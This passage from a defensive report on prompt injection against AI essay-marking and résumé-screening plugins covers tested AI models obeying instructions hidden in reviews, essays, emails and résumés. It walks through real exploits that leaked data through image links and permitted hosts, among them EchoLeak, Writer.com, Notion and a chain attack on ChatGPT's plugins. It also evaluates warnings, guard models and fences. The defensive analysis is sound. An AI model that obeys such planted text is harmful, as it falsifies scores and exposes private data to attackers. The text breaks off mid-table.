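A third experiment was closer to document scoring, because the attacker wrote only a product review and an honest customer asked the question. The review contained an instruction for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. Averaged over all the models, the attack succeeded in 6–13% of runs when the plugin gave the review the tool role, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the start and end of the review. The rate was 28–41% when the plugin appended the review to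 the system prompt.

Some of the more capable models did worst when the review was part of the system prompt. Without tags, o4-mini obeyed the review in nine or ten runs out of ten and Claude Sonnet 4 in seven to nine, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. Kaya and colleagues suggest that better models follow everything in the system prompt more closely, including the part a stranger wrote. If so, replacing an old model with a better one could make a badly built plugin easier to attack.

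When the review was given the user role, the attack succeeded in 24–38% of runs. This matters for essays because the usual advice is to put other people's text in a user message. The tool role was safer here, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The review arrived as a separate user message just after the customer's question, so a model could treat it as the customer's latest request. An essay sent with a clear request to mark it may have less influence.

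### What stricter system prompts did and did not stop

When strict system prompts explicitly prohibited coding, no model wrote code in response to an ordinary user message, and forged messages succeeded less often. But the same prompts did not stop misuse of the notification tool. With forged system messages, OpenAI's models misused the tool twice as often under the strictest prompt as under the weakest.

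The second result is more relevant to scoring. An operator can prohibit a chatbot that sells bottles from writing code because it has no reason to do so. But a marking model has to give marks, and a student who wants 1 point instead of 0 is only asking it to give a different mark. The attacker in the notification experiment also wanted a permitted action with different content. If the comparison holds, instructing the model to stick to marking would do little to protect the marks.

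Kaya and colleagues reduced misuse of tools by 40–75% by using a language model to rewrite the tool's instructions. The new instructions required the chatbot to ignore any attempt to change how it used the tool, and to send only the listed topics to the one approved channel. A scoring prompt could include a similar rule, such as that nothing in the essay can set a mark, but the researchers didn't test this.

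Their other prototype, UGCBuster, finds the parts of a web page that hold reviews and comments so that the plugin can leave them out. In a test on three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. It would be no use for marking essays, because it would remove the whole essay.

### How the vendors responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the forgeable histories to all eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the vendor of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its servers and introduced stricter system prompts, which protected about half of the affected websites. Another vendor said some customers' workflows depended on changing messages, so it left the fault in place and added a warning to its logs. The other six didn't reply or hadn't fixed the problem when the researchers published.

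The researchers told two vendors about the risk from reviews, and neither acted on it. This may be because the risk is harder to fix than forged histories. A vendor can stop forged histories with a standard technique that customers won't notice, but removing reviews could make the chatbot less useful, and labelling them correctly only reduces the risk.

### What carries over to document scoring

Forged conversation histories are less of a danger in document scoring, because the student normally has no conversation with the model. They would matter in a plugin that gives students feedback on drafts, if the backend accepted earlier messages or instructions from the student's browser along with the essay.

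Wrong roles matter at least as much in scoring plugins as in chatbots, but the 13% exposure rate doesn't apply to scoring plugins because they send untrusted content to the model every time someone uses them. A shop may have no reviews, or its chatbot may never receive them. An injected essay normally affects only its own mark, whereas an injected review can affect many customers.

### Who may choose the document and the prompt?

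Some of the most damaging faults in AI products are outside the model. In 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a site where McDonald's job applicants talk to a chatbot. According to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*, they first tried prompt injection, without success. They then found ordinary faults that gave access to the records of about 64 million applications. SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* reports that the chatbot's developer had left a default login on a test account and had failed to secure the interface that supplied applicants' chats. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records, and the developer fixed the problem the same day.

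One of McHire's faults was an insecure direct object reference. A system with this fault discloses or changes a record for anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether they are entitled to it. For example, it might let applicant 1001 see applicant 1002's file by changing a number.

The document identifier and prompt type in the request that Reyes described raise the same issue. He doesn't report a fault in either field, so an operator would have to ask the vendor about them. One question is whether the backend checks that the person making the request is allowed to mark that document. If it doesn't, a student might be able to read the feedback on someone else's essay or start a new assessment of their own.

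Developers of similar software have made this mistake repeatedly. NVD's *CVE-2026-10630*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an online course plugin that let users see other people's results by changing a result number. That plugin did not use AI, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12510* (2026) reports a similar fault in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin that provides chatbots and other AI functions. Users with basic accounts could read other people's private conversations. OSV's *CVE-2026-70487* (2026) reports that users of Open WebUI, a platform for running AI models on one's own server, could send the contents of another person's file to a model by naming the file. A scoring plugin with a fault like that could mark one student on another student's essay.

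The prompt type needs a separate check. Suppose a university has a strict prompt for final essays and a generous one for drafts. A student who could change the prompt type in the request could have a final essay marked as a draft, without hiding any text in the file. The backend can prevent this by looking up the correct prompt from the assignment instead of accepting the prompt type from the browser. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75798* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a version of AI Engine let anonymous visitors write the whole prompt and send the model any request they liked at the site owner's expense.

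### When a linked document changes after submission

Some plugins accept a link in place of a file, as AI Grade does for Google Docs and Slides. If a plugin fetches the document only when the teacher starts the marking, the student may have changed it since the deadline. A student could also add hidden text before the marking and delete it afterwards, so a teacher who opened the link later would see an essay without the hidden text that the model had read.

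A plugin designed to read a live document instead of a saved copy may score a different version from the one the teacher sees. This fault is not documented in any of the plugins named here. The closest real case is chatbots that copy their websites again at intervals, because a page that was harmless on the first visit may contain an injection on the next. A scoring plugin can avoid the problem by saving a copy at the deadline, scoring that copy and showing the same one to the teacher. The copy would also be evidence if the student appealed.

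### Where the API key sits

The operator's API key should stay on a server, where neither students nor ordinary staff can read it. Kaya and colleagues found a chatbot plugin, used by more than 130 websites, that called OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, so any visitor could copy the key. A key stored on a server can still leak. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-16954*, AI Engine showed its stored key to editors, although only administrators were supposed to see it. Even a hidden key can be misused if the plugin lets anyone send requests with it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15241* (2026) describes a shop chatbot that let strangers send requests billed to the owner.

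A thief with a stolen API key can spend the operator's money and perhaps stop the marking by using up the quota, but the key alone doesn't change any marks. The risk to the marks grows if the system prompt leaks as well. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6639* (2026) describes a WordPress plugin called AIWU that stored its AI tasks under consecutive numbers, so anyone could count through them and collect the prompts, the model settings and the API key. A student with the equivalent information about a scoring plugin could build a private copy and try injections until one worked, without submitting anything. The student would also see everything the model wrote, whereas the automated attacker that Li and colleagues tested against grading models learned little because it saw only scores.

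An attacker could exploit the most serious of these faults without prompt injection. AI Engine exposed an access token to anyone who asked for it if a particular setting was switched on. With the token, an attacker could create an administrator account, according to Wordfence's *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* (2025). The plugin was in use on 100,000 websites, according to the title of Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025), but only those with the setting switched on were at risk. On a site that marked essays, an administrator could probably change the marks directly.

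The developers fixed that fault in version 3.1.4, but Wordfence lists ten more in the same plugin from the end of July to the end of September 2026. Three of them involve unchecked identifiers. Popular software attracts more people looking for faults, so a long list doesn't prove that a plugin is worse than its competitors. Scoring plugins with a few dozen users may have short lists because hardly anyone has examined them.

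### Does a secret system prompt protect the score?

Hiding the system prompt from students is an unreliable defense against manipulation, because prompts are hard to keep secret. Kaya and colleagues extracted 219 of them from chatbots, and four of the 17 plugins displayed the system prompt in plain text. A scoring plugin that returns written comments could leak its prompt in the feedback if the essay contained an instruction to include it. Restricting the model to fixed replies may not prevent leaks either, as the security firm Praetorian argues in *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*.

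An attacker could guess most of what many prompts contain. Of the prompts extracted from live chatbots, 31% were exact copies of a published template and 76% contained most of one. In education, the most useful part of the prompt is often the marking scheme, which good teachers give to their students anyway.

Secrecy also failed to stop many of the attacks that Li and colleagues designed for a student who hadn't seen the rubric. Keeping the prompt private may make it harder to rehearse an attack or imitate the operator's wording. But an operator should assume that some students will read the prompt, and should leave out anything that has to stay secret, such as a password or the model answer to an upcoming exam.

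## What harm can follow once the answer is stored, shown or acted on?

A model's answer can contain text chosen by whoever wrote the document, so the rest of the software should treat the answer as no more trustworthy than the document. If the backend keeps only a numeric score, the worst result is a wrong score. But if it shows the model's comments in a browser, or lets the model open other files and send messages, a malicious document can expose data about people unconnected to it.

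The underlying fault is improper output handling, which OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes in its list of risks as *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. OWASP defines it as passing a model's output to other software without enough checking or cleaning. People can steer that output through the prompt, so OWASP compares the fault to giving them indirect access to extra functions. It treats overreliance, or depending too much on the answer being right, as a separate problem. For example, a lecturer who accepts an inflated mark is relying too much on the model, while a backend that lets a program hidden in the feedback run is handling the output badly, even if the mark is correct.

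OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, and web developers already assume that user input may be hostile. For a marking plugin, this means handling the model's comments as if the student had typed them directly onto the lecturer's screen.

### Finding the score in the answer

The model returns text, which the backend has to parse to find the marks. None of the plugins named so far has a documented fault here, but one could arise. For example, a backend might look for the word "Total" and record the first number after it. If the model's comment on structure quotes a sentence from the essay that contains "Total" followed by a 9, the backend could record a 9 even though the model gave the essay 5. The student only needs the model to quote that sentence, so this could work even with a model that ignores every injected command.

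Developers often ask the model for labelled fields instead of free text, which makes this kind of mistake less likely. But a backend that copies every field into its records might accept one the developers never requested, such as a field saying that a lecturer has approved the mark. A strict backend would accept only five marks, each 0, 1 or 2. It would reject a mark of 20, but not the 1 for use of sources that the invented essay needs to pass.

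Attackers already imitate data formats in the text that a model receives. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, hid text on a web page that advertised a fictional camera. The hidden text began and ended with punctuation that a program might use to separate search results, so the words in between could look like a message from the search engine.

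### Seven assistants and four altered summaries

An injection can also leave the backend with no usable score. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) uploaded Word files to seven commercial AI services and requested an ordinary task, such as a summary. Each file had one instruction in the middle of otherwise harmless text, and the researchers tried four different instructions. The last column of the table gives the likely consequence if a scoring plugin produced the same kind of answer.

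| What the instruction asked for | Services that followed it | Possible result in a scoring plugin |
|---|---|---|
| A message that the file could not be processed | 3 of 7 | The backend receives no score |
| An unrelated sentence instead of the summary | 3 of 7 | The student's own words appear as feedback |
| A recommendation to visit a website | 4 of 7 | The feedback contains a link the student chose |
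| A description of the document as outdated and useless | 5 of 7 | The verdict changes |

Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT with GPT-4o ignored all four. These counts are rough because the results show only whether each attack worked, and Kimi sometimes responded differently to identical tests. All seven services have also changed since. Still, the instruction that worked most often was the one most similar to a false score. It is also the hardest to notice, because the answer still looks like a summary of the right document.

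A missing score is easier to notice than a wrong one, but the backend still has to handle it. If it records a 0, a technical error could make an honest student fail. If it sends the file to a human reviewer, a job applicant who expected a low score might prefer that to being scored by the plugin.

### When a stored answer returns to a prompt

Saving the answer creates two risks. The simpler is SQL injection, because the model's comment could contain database code. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for model output, just as for anything a user types.

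The other risk arises if a model later reads what the backend saved. A plugin might send last term's feedback along with a new essay and ask for a comment on the student's progress. If the old feedback contains an instruction copied from the old essay, the model could follow it this time. The instruction is now part of the university's own records, so a lecturer who searched the new essay for hidden text would not find it.

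Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, showed how text can gain trust by being saved and read again. They attacked ChatGPT when it ran GPT-4 and still had its old plugin system. The attacker controlled one web page and nothing else, and the aim was to steal the chat history of anyone who asked ChatGPT to read that page. The attack had four stages:

1. A web plugin fetched the page, and the injected text made ChatGPT call a second plugin, which saved the conversation as an online document. ChatGPT normally asked the user to confirm such a step, but it accepted a confirmation written on the web page.
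2. The attacker now needed the document's address. ChatGPT could send it by displaying an image from the attacker's server with the address attached, but a safety check blocked newly built links of this kind. The injected text therefore had ChatGPT save the link in another document.
3. ChatGPT read that document back, which put the link into the conversation.
4. The safety check treated links that had already appeared in the conversation as safe. ChatGPT displayed the image, and the attacker's server received the address.

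The attack worked with all eight web plugins that Wu and colleagues tried, and they reported the faults to OpenAI. The safety check assessed the link by where it had last been and ignored who had written it. Any system that stores text could make the same mistake, including a scoring plugin that treats saved feedback as more trustworthy than the essay it was based on.

Wu and colleagues also found that a file uploaded in one chat session was still readable in a later one, even after the user had deleted the first session. This happened within a single user's account, so it did not expose the file to strangers. But a user who merged all the files in the new session and shared the result could have passed on a confidential document they thought they had deleted.

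Many AI assistants now have a memory, which stores facts and preferences and adds them to later conversations, and some businesses are already trying to inject text into it. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that, over 60 days, its researchers had found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The prompts told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. Most came from website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page, and clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools for making such buttons were available.

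These were attempts, and Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time. They arrived through links, although Microsoft lists documents as another possible route. A plugin that sends each essay to the model in a separate call has no memory to corrupt. A recruiter who uploads résumés to a personal assistant with memory switched on is more exposed, because one applicant's text could influence how the assistant describes later applicants.

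### Feedback that runs a program or loads a picture

Web pages are written in HTML, which can contain code as well as text. Many applications also accept Markdown, a simpler notation for headings, links and images, and convert it to HTML. If an application puts the model's comments on a page without first neutralising any code in them, the browser may run that code, which is called cross-site scripting. In a marking system, the code would run while the lecturer was logged in and could do whatever the lecturer's page allows, perhaps including changing marks.

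An attacker can steal data without running any code. When a page contains an image, the browser automatically requests it from the image's address, which can include other text. If injected text makes the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with somebody's private data, the browser sends that data to the attacker as soon as the answer appears, and the user may see only a broken image.

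Many sites limit this with a content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load content. It blocks requests to unlisted servers, but not to a listed service that outsiders can also use.

Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses, had this weakness. Willison (2023) recounts in *Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection* how Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor (not the guard model of the same name) put hidden text on a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant added an image whose address contained part of the user's uploaded files. The image was on a large hosting service that Writer.com's policy allowed and where anyone could rent space. The researchers reported the leak on 29 November 2023. Writer.com replied on 5 December that it didn't consider this a security issue, but the leak appeared to be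 fixed by 18 December.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a similar leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past four protections. The attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it might retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions.

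The first protection was a filter for injected commands, which the email got past because it was worded like an ordinary request to a human colleague. The second removed links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The third was the need for the employee to click the link, which using an image made unnecessary. The fourth was the content security policy, which blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address it received. The injected text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would have had little chance of tracing the cause.

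Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product. The Writer.com demonstration had shown a similar theft in 2023, but EchoLeak was more serious because the attacker could choose a victim and needed only an email address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything.

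The official record for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, classes it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. That matches this account, since Copilot's answer did no harm until a browser displayed it. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's database listed it as 7.5. Both assessments treated the attack as easy and as exposing confidential data, but only Microsoft judged that it could also reach beyond the faulty component and alter some information. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

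*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar leak in the same Copilot product that required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. PromptArmor also obtained parts of more than 40 emails from a single answer in the email application Superhuman, using an image address that filled in and submitted a Google form. According to Willison (2026), Superhuman's policy allowed images from Google Docs, and the company issued a fix.

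Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in its search function. Microsoft had added a step that turned any code in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already sent the image request through Microsoft's search engine Bing, which the policy allowed. Microsoft has patched this flaw too. In August 2026 it patched another Copilot leak, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

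The Writer.com, EchoLeak, Superhuman and SearchLeak attacks all depended on an address that the content security policy allowed. An operator who asks a vendor whether its plugin has such a policy should therefore also ask which outside services it allows.

### A résumé that exposed a hiring tracker

The case closest to document scoring involves Notion, an application for notes and shared documents. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a recruiter uploads a candidate's résumé and asks Notion's assistant to update a document that tracks applicants. The résumé contains tiny white text covered by a white square. This hidden text makes the assistant collect all the text in the tracker, add it to an image address, and insert that image into the tracker.

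Notion displayed a warning about the outside address and asked for approval, but it had already saved the edit. The recruiter's browser had therefore requested the image before the recruiter could answer, so refusing the edit did not prevent the leak. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the attacker's server received salary expectations, comments on candidates, details of the job and the company's diversity goals.

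PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through a company that screens such reports, and the company closed the report as not applicable five days later. Notion's own staff apparently learned of the flaw only when PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, and they had a fix running by the next day. Notion also scans uploaded files for injections, but PromptArmor did not try to defeat the scan, so we can learn little from the demonstration about how well the scan works.

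The approval step failed here because it came too late. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, it failed because ChatGPT accepted the attacker's confirmation as the user's. A lecturer's approval of a mark also comes too late if the lecturer has already had to open the feedback on screen to review it.

### When software acts on the answer

Many plugins leave the decision to a person, but an operator can connect the score directly to an action. If software rejects every candidate who scores below 60, a false score can determine the outcome without human review. If the software emails the model's comments, it may send an outsider's text under the operator's name. OWASP warns that model output in email templates can lead to phishing, meaning messages that trick readers into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. For essays, this risk is small if the feedback goes only to the lecturer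 and the student who wrote the essay. It grows if the message goes to other people, such as a hiring panel.

An assistant with tools can do more damage because the model selects some of the actions. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram demonstrated an attack on the newly released Notion 3.0. Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* explains that hidden text in a PDF made Notion's agent read a confidential client list, build a web address containing the names and revenue figures, and pass it to the search tool. Every search sends information out, so even a tool meant to bring information in can leak data. Notion responded by extending its detection to more kinds of injection, including text hidden in attachments, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). The flaw in the hiring tracker, which came to light three months later,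 let data out by a different route.

Such a leak may leave no trace on the victim's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent search a user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the case is not evidence that anyone exploited it against real victims.

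### Several documents in one prompt

So far, the false score has belonged to the person who injected the text. That changes if the backend puts several documents into one prompt. Operators have a reason to do this, because a long marking scheme costs money each time the model reads it, and five essays in one prompt need it only once. (Bulk marking does not require this, since the backend can also make a separate call for each essay.)

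In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) combined questions in groups of five and added a hostile instruction to one question in each group, meant to affect all five answers. Some instructions added unwanted content, such as a link, and others changed the reasoning or the result. Averaged over both kinds, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of answers with GPT-4o and 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instruction targeted the reasoning on mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92% to about 25%.

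Groups of ten were almost as vulnerable as groups of five. The attack worked best when it was in the first question of the group, so if a backend sent essays in alphabetical order, an injection's success could depend partly on the student's surname. These models are now old, and the tasks were mathematics and reading questions, so the rates may not apply to marking with a current model.

Injected text in one essay can lower the marks of other essays in the same prompt. If it takes one mark off each, a classmate whose essay deserves 6 gets 5 and fails. A lecturer who checks the classmate's essay for hidden text won't find the cause, because the injected text is in the other essay. In the experiment, only number labels separated the questions and the answers, so an injection that made the model add or skip an answer could also cause the backend to give one student another's mark.

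Job applicants and sellers compete directly, so they can gain by lowering a rival's ranking, while a student gains little by lowering a classmate's mark unless marks are relative. In the camera experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, Bing recommended two similar fictional cameras when neither page contained an injection. When one page contained hidden text, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as its rival, and the change came from fewer recommendations for the rival. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) found that text in one document could also take over a model's comparison of several documents, and that stronger models such as GPT-4 were more susceptible. Yue and Yao saw a similar pattern, except in Claude.

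Baxi and colleagues also put the ten résumés they ranked in a single prompt, but they did not study how an injection affected the other candidates. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses a safer arrangement, in which the model scores each résumé separately and ordinary software compares the scores. An injected résumé can still outrank an honest one by getting a higher score, but its text is not in the prompt when the model scores the honest one.

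When several people's documents share a prompt, an instruction injected into one could also expose text from the others. Lian and colleagues typed a password into a chat with Grok 3, then uploaded a file containing an injected instruction. Grok copied the password into a link and recommended that the user visit it. If five essays shared a prompt, a student might similarly get the model to include a classmate's text in the feedback. Nobody in these studies tested that, but the model would only need to copy text it had already received.

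### How the worst outcome grows

*Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Willison's definition of the "lethal trifecta", three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Every document-scoring plugin has the second because its job is to read untrusted documents, so the worst harm it can cause depends mainly on the other two.

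| What the plugin can do | Worst likely outcome | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Read one document and return a number | A false score | The operator, and anyone competing with the author |
| Also read other files and return comments | Private text from those files appears in the comments | Also the people described in the files |
| Also send data out, through a tool or an image | The attacker receives the private text without anyone noticing | The same people, with little chance of finding out |

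The first plugin holds hardly anything worth stealing, since the document already belongs to its author. With the second, the danger depends on who reads the feedback. If only the lecturer reads it, a classmate's text in the feedback is a strange mistake that the lecturer may notice. If the plugin sends feedback straight to the student, it can leak a classmate's text to that student even though the model has no internet access.

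A plugin that can read other files leaks far less if it returns only marks. Five marks of 0, 1 or 2 allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations, enough to encode about one letter per submission if the student sees all five, so copying a classmate's essay would take thousands of submissions. But a single mark could still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain classmate had passed.

A developer can also create the third kind of plugin by accident, even without giving the model an email account or a search tool. If the plugin can read other students' files and the marking screen displays images from the model's comments, the lecturer's browser will send out data from those files when it loads the images.

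## How well do warnings, filters and model training protect the score?

Developers have four main ways to stop instructions injected into a document from changing its score. They can put a warning in the system prompt, check the document with a guard model, mark where the document begins and ends, or use a model trained to ignore commands in data. Each has made some attacks on real models less successful, but none has stopped every kind of attack, and some also cause honest people to lose a good result.

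### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defence is to warn the model that the document may try to manipulate it. Li and colleagues, who attacked five models that grade exam answers, tested three such warnings separately and together. The first came before the student's answer, which was enclosed in markers, and told the grader not to treat anything between them as an instruction. The second came straight after the answer and listed common tricks to disregard, such as fake rubrics and claims of authority. The third came at the end of the prompt and reminded the grader that only the operator's rubric was valid.

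These warnings changed honest students' marks by less than 1%. But the average success rate across the three kinds of attack stayed above 30% for every grader except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

How much the warnings helped depended on both the model and the attack. With Qwen3-4B, handwritten commands had succeeded on 39% to 92% of answers, depending on the question set, and the warnings cut this to an average of 23%. The 32 fake graded examples still succeeded on 84% of answers with the same model, about as often as before. With Llama-3.1-8B, commands that had worked on every answer still worked on 95%.

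A warning may do more if it comes before the student's text. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the answer cut the model's attention to an injected command by about 55%, compared with 28% and 32% for the two later warnings. Li and colleagues suggest that an early warning shapes how the model interprets the answer, whereas a late one has to correct an existing interpretation. However, they measured attention, not scores, in one small model, and the early warning also differed in wording and markers. An operator can still put the warning first, since this takes no extra work.

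In hiring, a different warning did much more harm. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, had models rate real LinkedIn profiles as no match, a potential match or a strong match for a job. Their one-sentence warning told the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. Among candidates who had injected nothing, the share the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%.

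The wording of the warnings probably explains much of the difference. The exam warnings mostly told the grader to ignore manipulation and mark the rest of the answer. The hiring warning told the model to penalize manipulation, so a false alarm could lead it to reject an honest applicant. The studies also measured harm differently. A small drop in a candidate's assessment can turn an acceptance into a rejection, but the same drop would hardly change an average mark.

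Mu and colleagues found that the same warning protected some models far better than others. When the injected text came at the end of the résumé, the warning cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 2% with GPT-4o mini, but only from 90% to 47% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. An operator who changes models can't assume that the same warning will still work.

In one case, more reasoning (text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers) reduced successful attacks more than the warning did. Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded about 95% of the time on the lowest reasoning setting. The warning reduced this to about 32%, and a high reasoning setting with no warning reduced it to about 21%. More reasoning makes each assessment slower and more expensive, so an operator with thousands of documents might choose a lower setting.

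### Guard models

A guard model can check the document before grading and reject it if it seems to contain an injection. Another can check the grader's explanation afterwards. Li and colleagues added this second check because some graders wrote that they were following an updated instruction.

The researchers tried several existing guard models without training them further. The two best were PIGuard, a classifier trained on known injections, and OSS-Guard, which follows a written policy. The table shows the share of injected answers each caught.

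| Attack | PIGuard | OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten commands | 94% | 96% |
| Text written by an automated attacker | 88% | 7% |
| 32 fake graded examples | 78% | 3% |

An operator who tested the two with only the handwritten commands would have chosen OSS-Guard, which missed almost everything else. Those commands used well-known tricks of the kind that guard models learn from.

PIGuard was also weaker on essays than its averages suggest. It caught nearly all the handwritten commands in short exam answers but only about three-quarters of those in essays of 150 to 550 words. Perhaps a command stands out less in a longer text. If so, commands in a dissertation would be even harder to catch, but the experiment included nothing that long.

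At least 98% of PIGuard's flags were correct, but between a third and half of the answers in these tests contained an injection. If injections were as rare in essays as in the hireEZ résumés, most of its flags would be false alarms.

Li and colleagues then compared PIGuard with the warnings. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Grader | Commands, with warnings | Commands, with PIGuard | Fake examples, with warnings | Fake examples, with PIGuard |
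|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

PIGuard did better in every row, but its figures are a best case, because Li and colleagues assumed that every answer it flagged would then get exactly the mark it would have received without the injection. In practice, a person or another program has to find the injected text, remove it and have the answer marked again, and a guard that returns only a flag doesn't show where that text is. The warnings needed no such assumption, because the grader marked every answer.

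### A fence around the document

Channel separation means building the prompt so that the model can tell untrusted content from instructions and treats that content only as data. The simplest version, a fence, puts markers before and after the document and states in the system prompt that nothing between them is an instruction. The exam warnings already include a fence, since the markers and the statement are two of their main ideas.

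*ResumeShield*, an open-source tool by the independent researcher Jay Barach, combines a fence with three filters:

1. The first filter keeps only the text that a browser would display.
2. The second deletes invisible characters and replaces foreign letters that look like Latin ones.
3. The third replaces known injection phrases with a visible note that something has been removed.
4. The tool then deletes any copies of the fence markers from the résumé, so that a candidate can't close the fence early, and puts the real markers around the remaining text.

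Barach tested the tool on 104 invented résumés. Of these, 72 contained injected commands, half in well-known wordings and half in paraphrases meant to get past the third filter. An attack counted as successful if the screener followed the injected command, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the résumé moved up to the best verdict.

| Defences switched on | Attack success rate |
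|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Phrase removal only | 61.1% |
| Removal of undisplayed text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

The zeros don't measure how well a real model respects a fence, because the screener in this experiment was a short program rather than a language model. Barach wrote it to obey any command it recognised outside the fence and ignore every command inside, so the fence had to score 0%. The 100% in the first row is also built into the program, whereas real models often ignore injected commands even without a defence.

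Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect a fence only partly. He still argues that separation would outperform filtering with a real model, but that ranking depends on the same assumption. The filters removed five-sixths of the attacks, so a fence would beat them only if it made a real model obey injected instructions less than a sixth as often as usual. The experiment can't show whether a fence has that effect on any real model.

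The filter results are more informative because they show how many of the injected commands each filter removed. But they come from résumés that one person invented, and the tool doesn't yet handle PDF or Word files, which most applicants and students submit.

Even so, a fence is worth adding, though an operator shouldn't rely on it. The process takes less than half a millisecond per résumé, and the markers and statement add only about 55 tokens to the prompt. Barach points out that a fence also offers no protection against a visible false claim. It instructs the model to treat the résumé as data, and an invented qualification works by being read as data.

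### Can an attacker avoid both kinds of detector?

*ResumeShield* also produces a risk score from two kinds of detector, one for the wording of commands and one for signs of hidden text, such as invisible characters. Together they flagged 68 of the 72 injected résumés and none of the 32 clean ones. The four they missed contained paraphrased commands in ordinary visible text.

Barach concludes that attackers face a "concealment dilemma". They can avoid the first detector by paraphrasing, but the second will still catch them if they hide the text. If they leave it visible, a recruiter who opens the résumé will see a note addressed to the screening software.

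This argument works well for a one-page résumé that somebody reads. It is weaker when nobody opens the file, which may happen with low-ranked applicants or essays marked in bulk. A reader might also miss a visible command on page 40 of a dissertation.

The argument also depends on the second detector recognising every way of hiding text. Barach tested it on eight hiding methods that he had built it to find. PDFs allow many more, and a detector that flagged everything unusual would also flag honest people's documents.

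Attackers who use false evidence don't face the dilemma, because an exaggerated skill doesn't look odd on the page. The dilemma mainly limits attackers who use commands, which were the rarer kind of hidden text in real résumés.

### Essays disguised as tool output

An operator could also try to use message roles to separate the document from its instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, tool output has no authority, so a backend could present the document as the result of a tool call that the model never made. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected this to make models harder to manipulate, but in their tests it more often made them easier to manipulate.

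The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested seven models on three judging tasks: marking school maths answers as correct or incorrect, rating answers from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. For each model and prompt layout, another model wrote an injection, saw how well it worked on 20 questions, and revised it over seven rounds. The researchers repeated this 18 times and tried the best injection from each run on 60 new questions. The same text had to work on every question, as a student might prepare one text for a whole exam.

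The table shows average success rates on the maths task for five of the models. The injected text contained no attempt at a solution.

| Model | Everything in one user message | Instructions in system message | Answer as tool output | System message plus warning | Tool output plus warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
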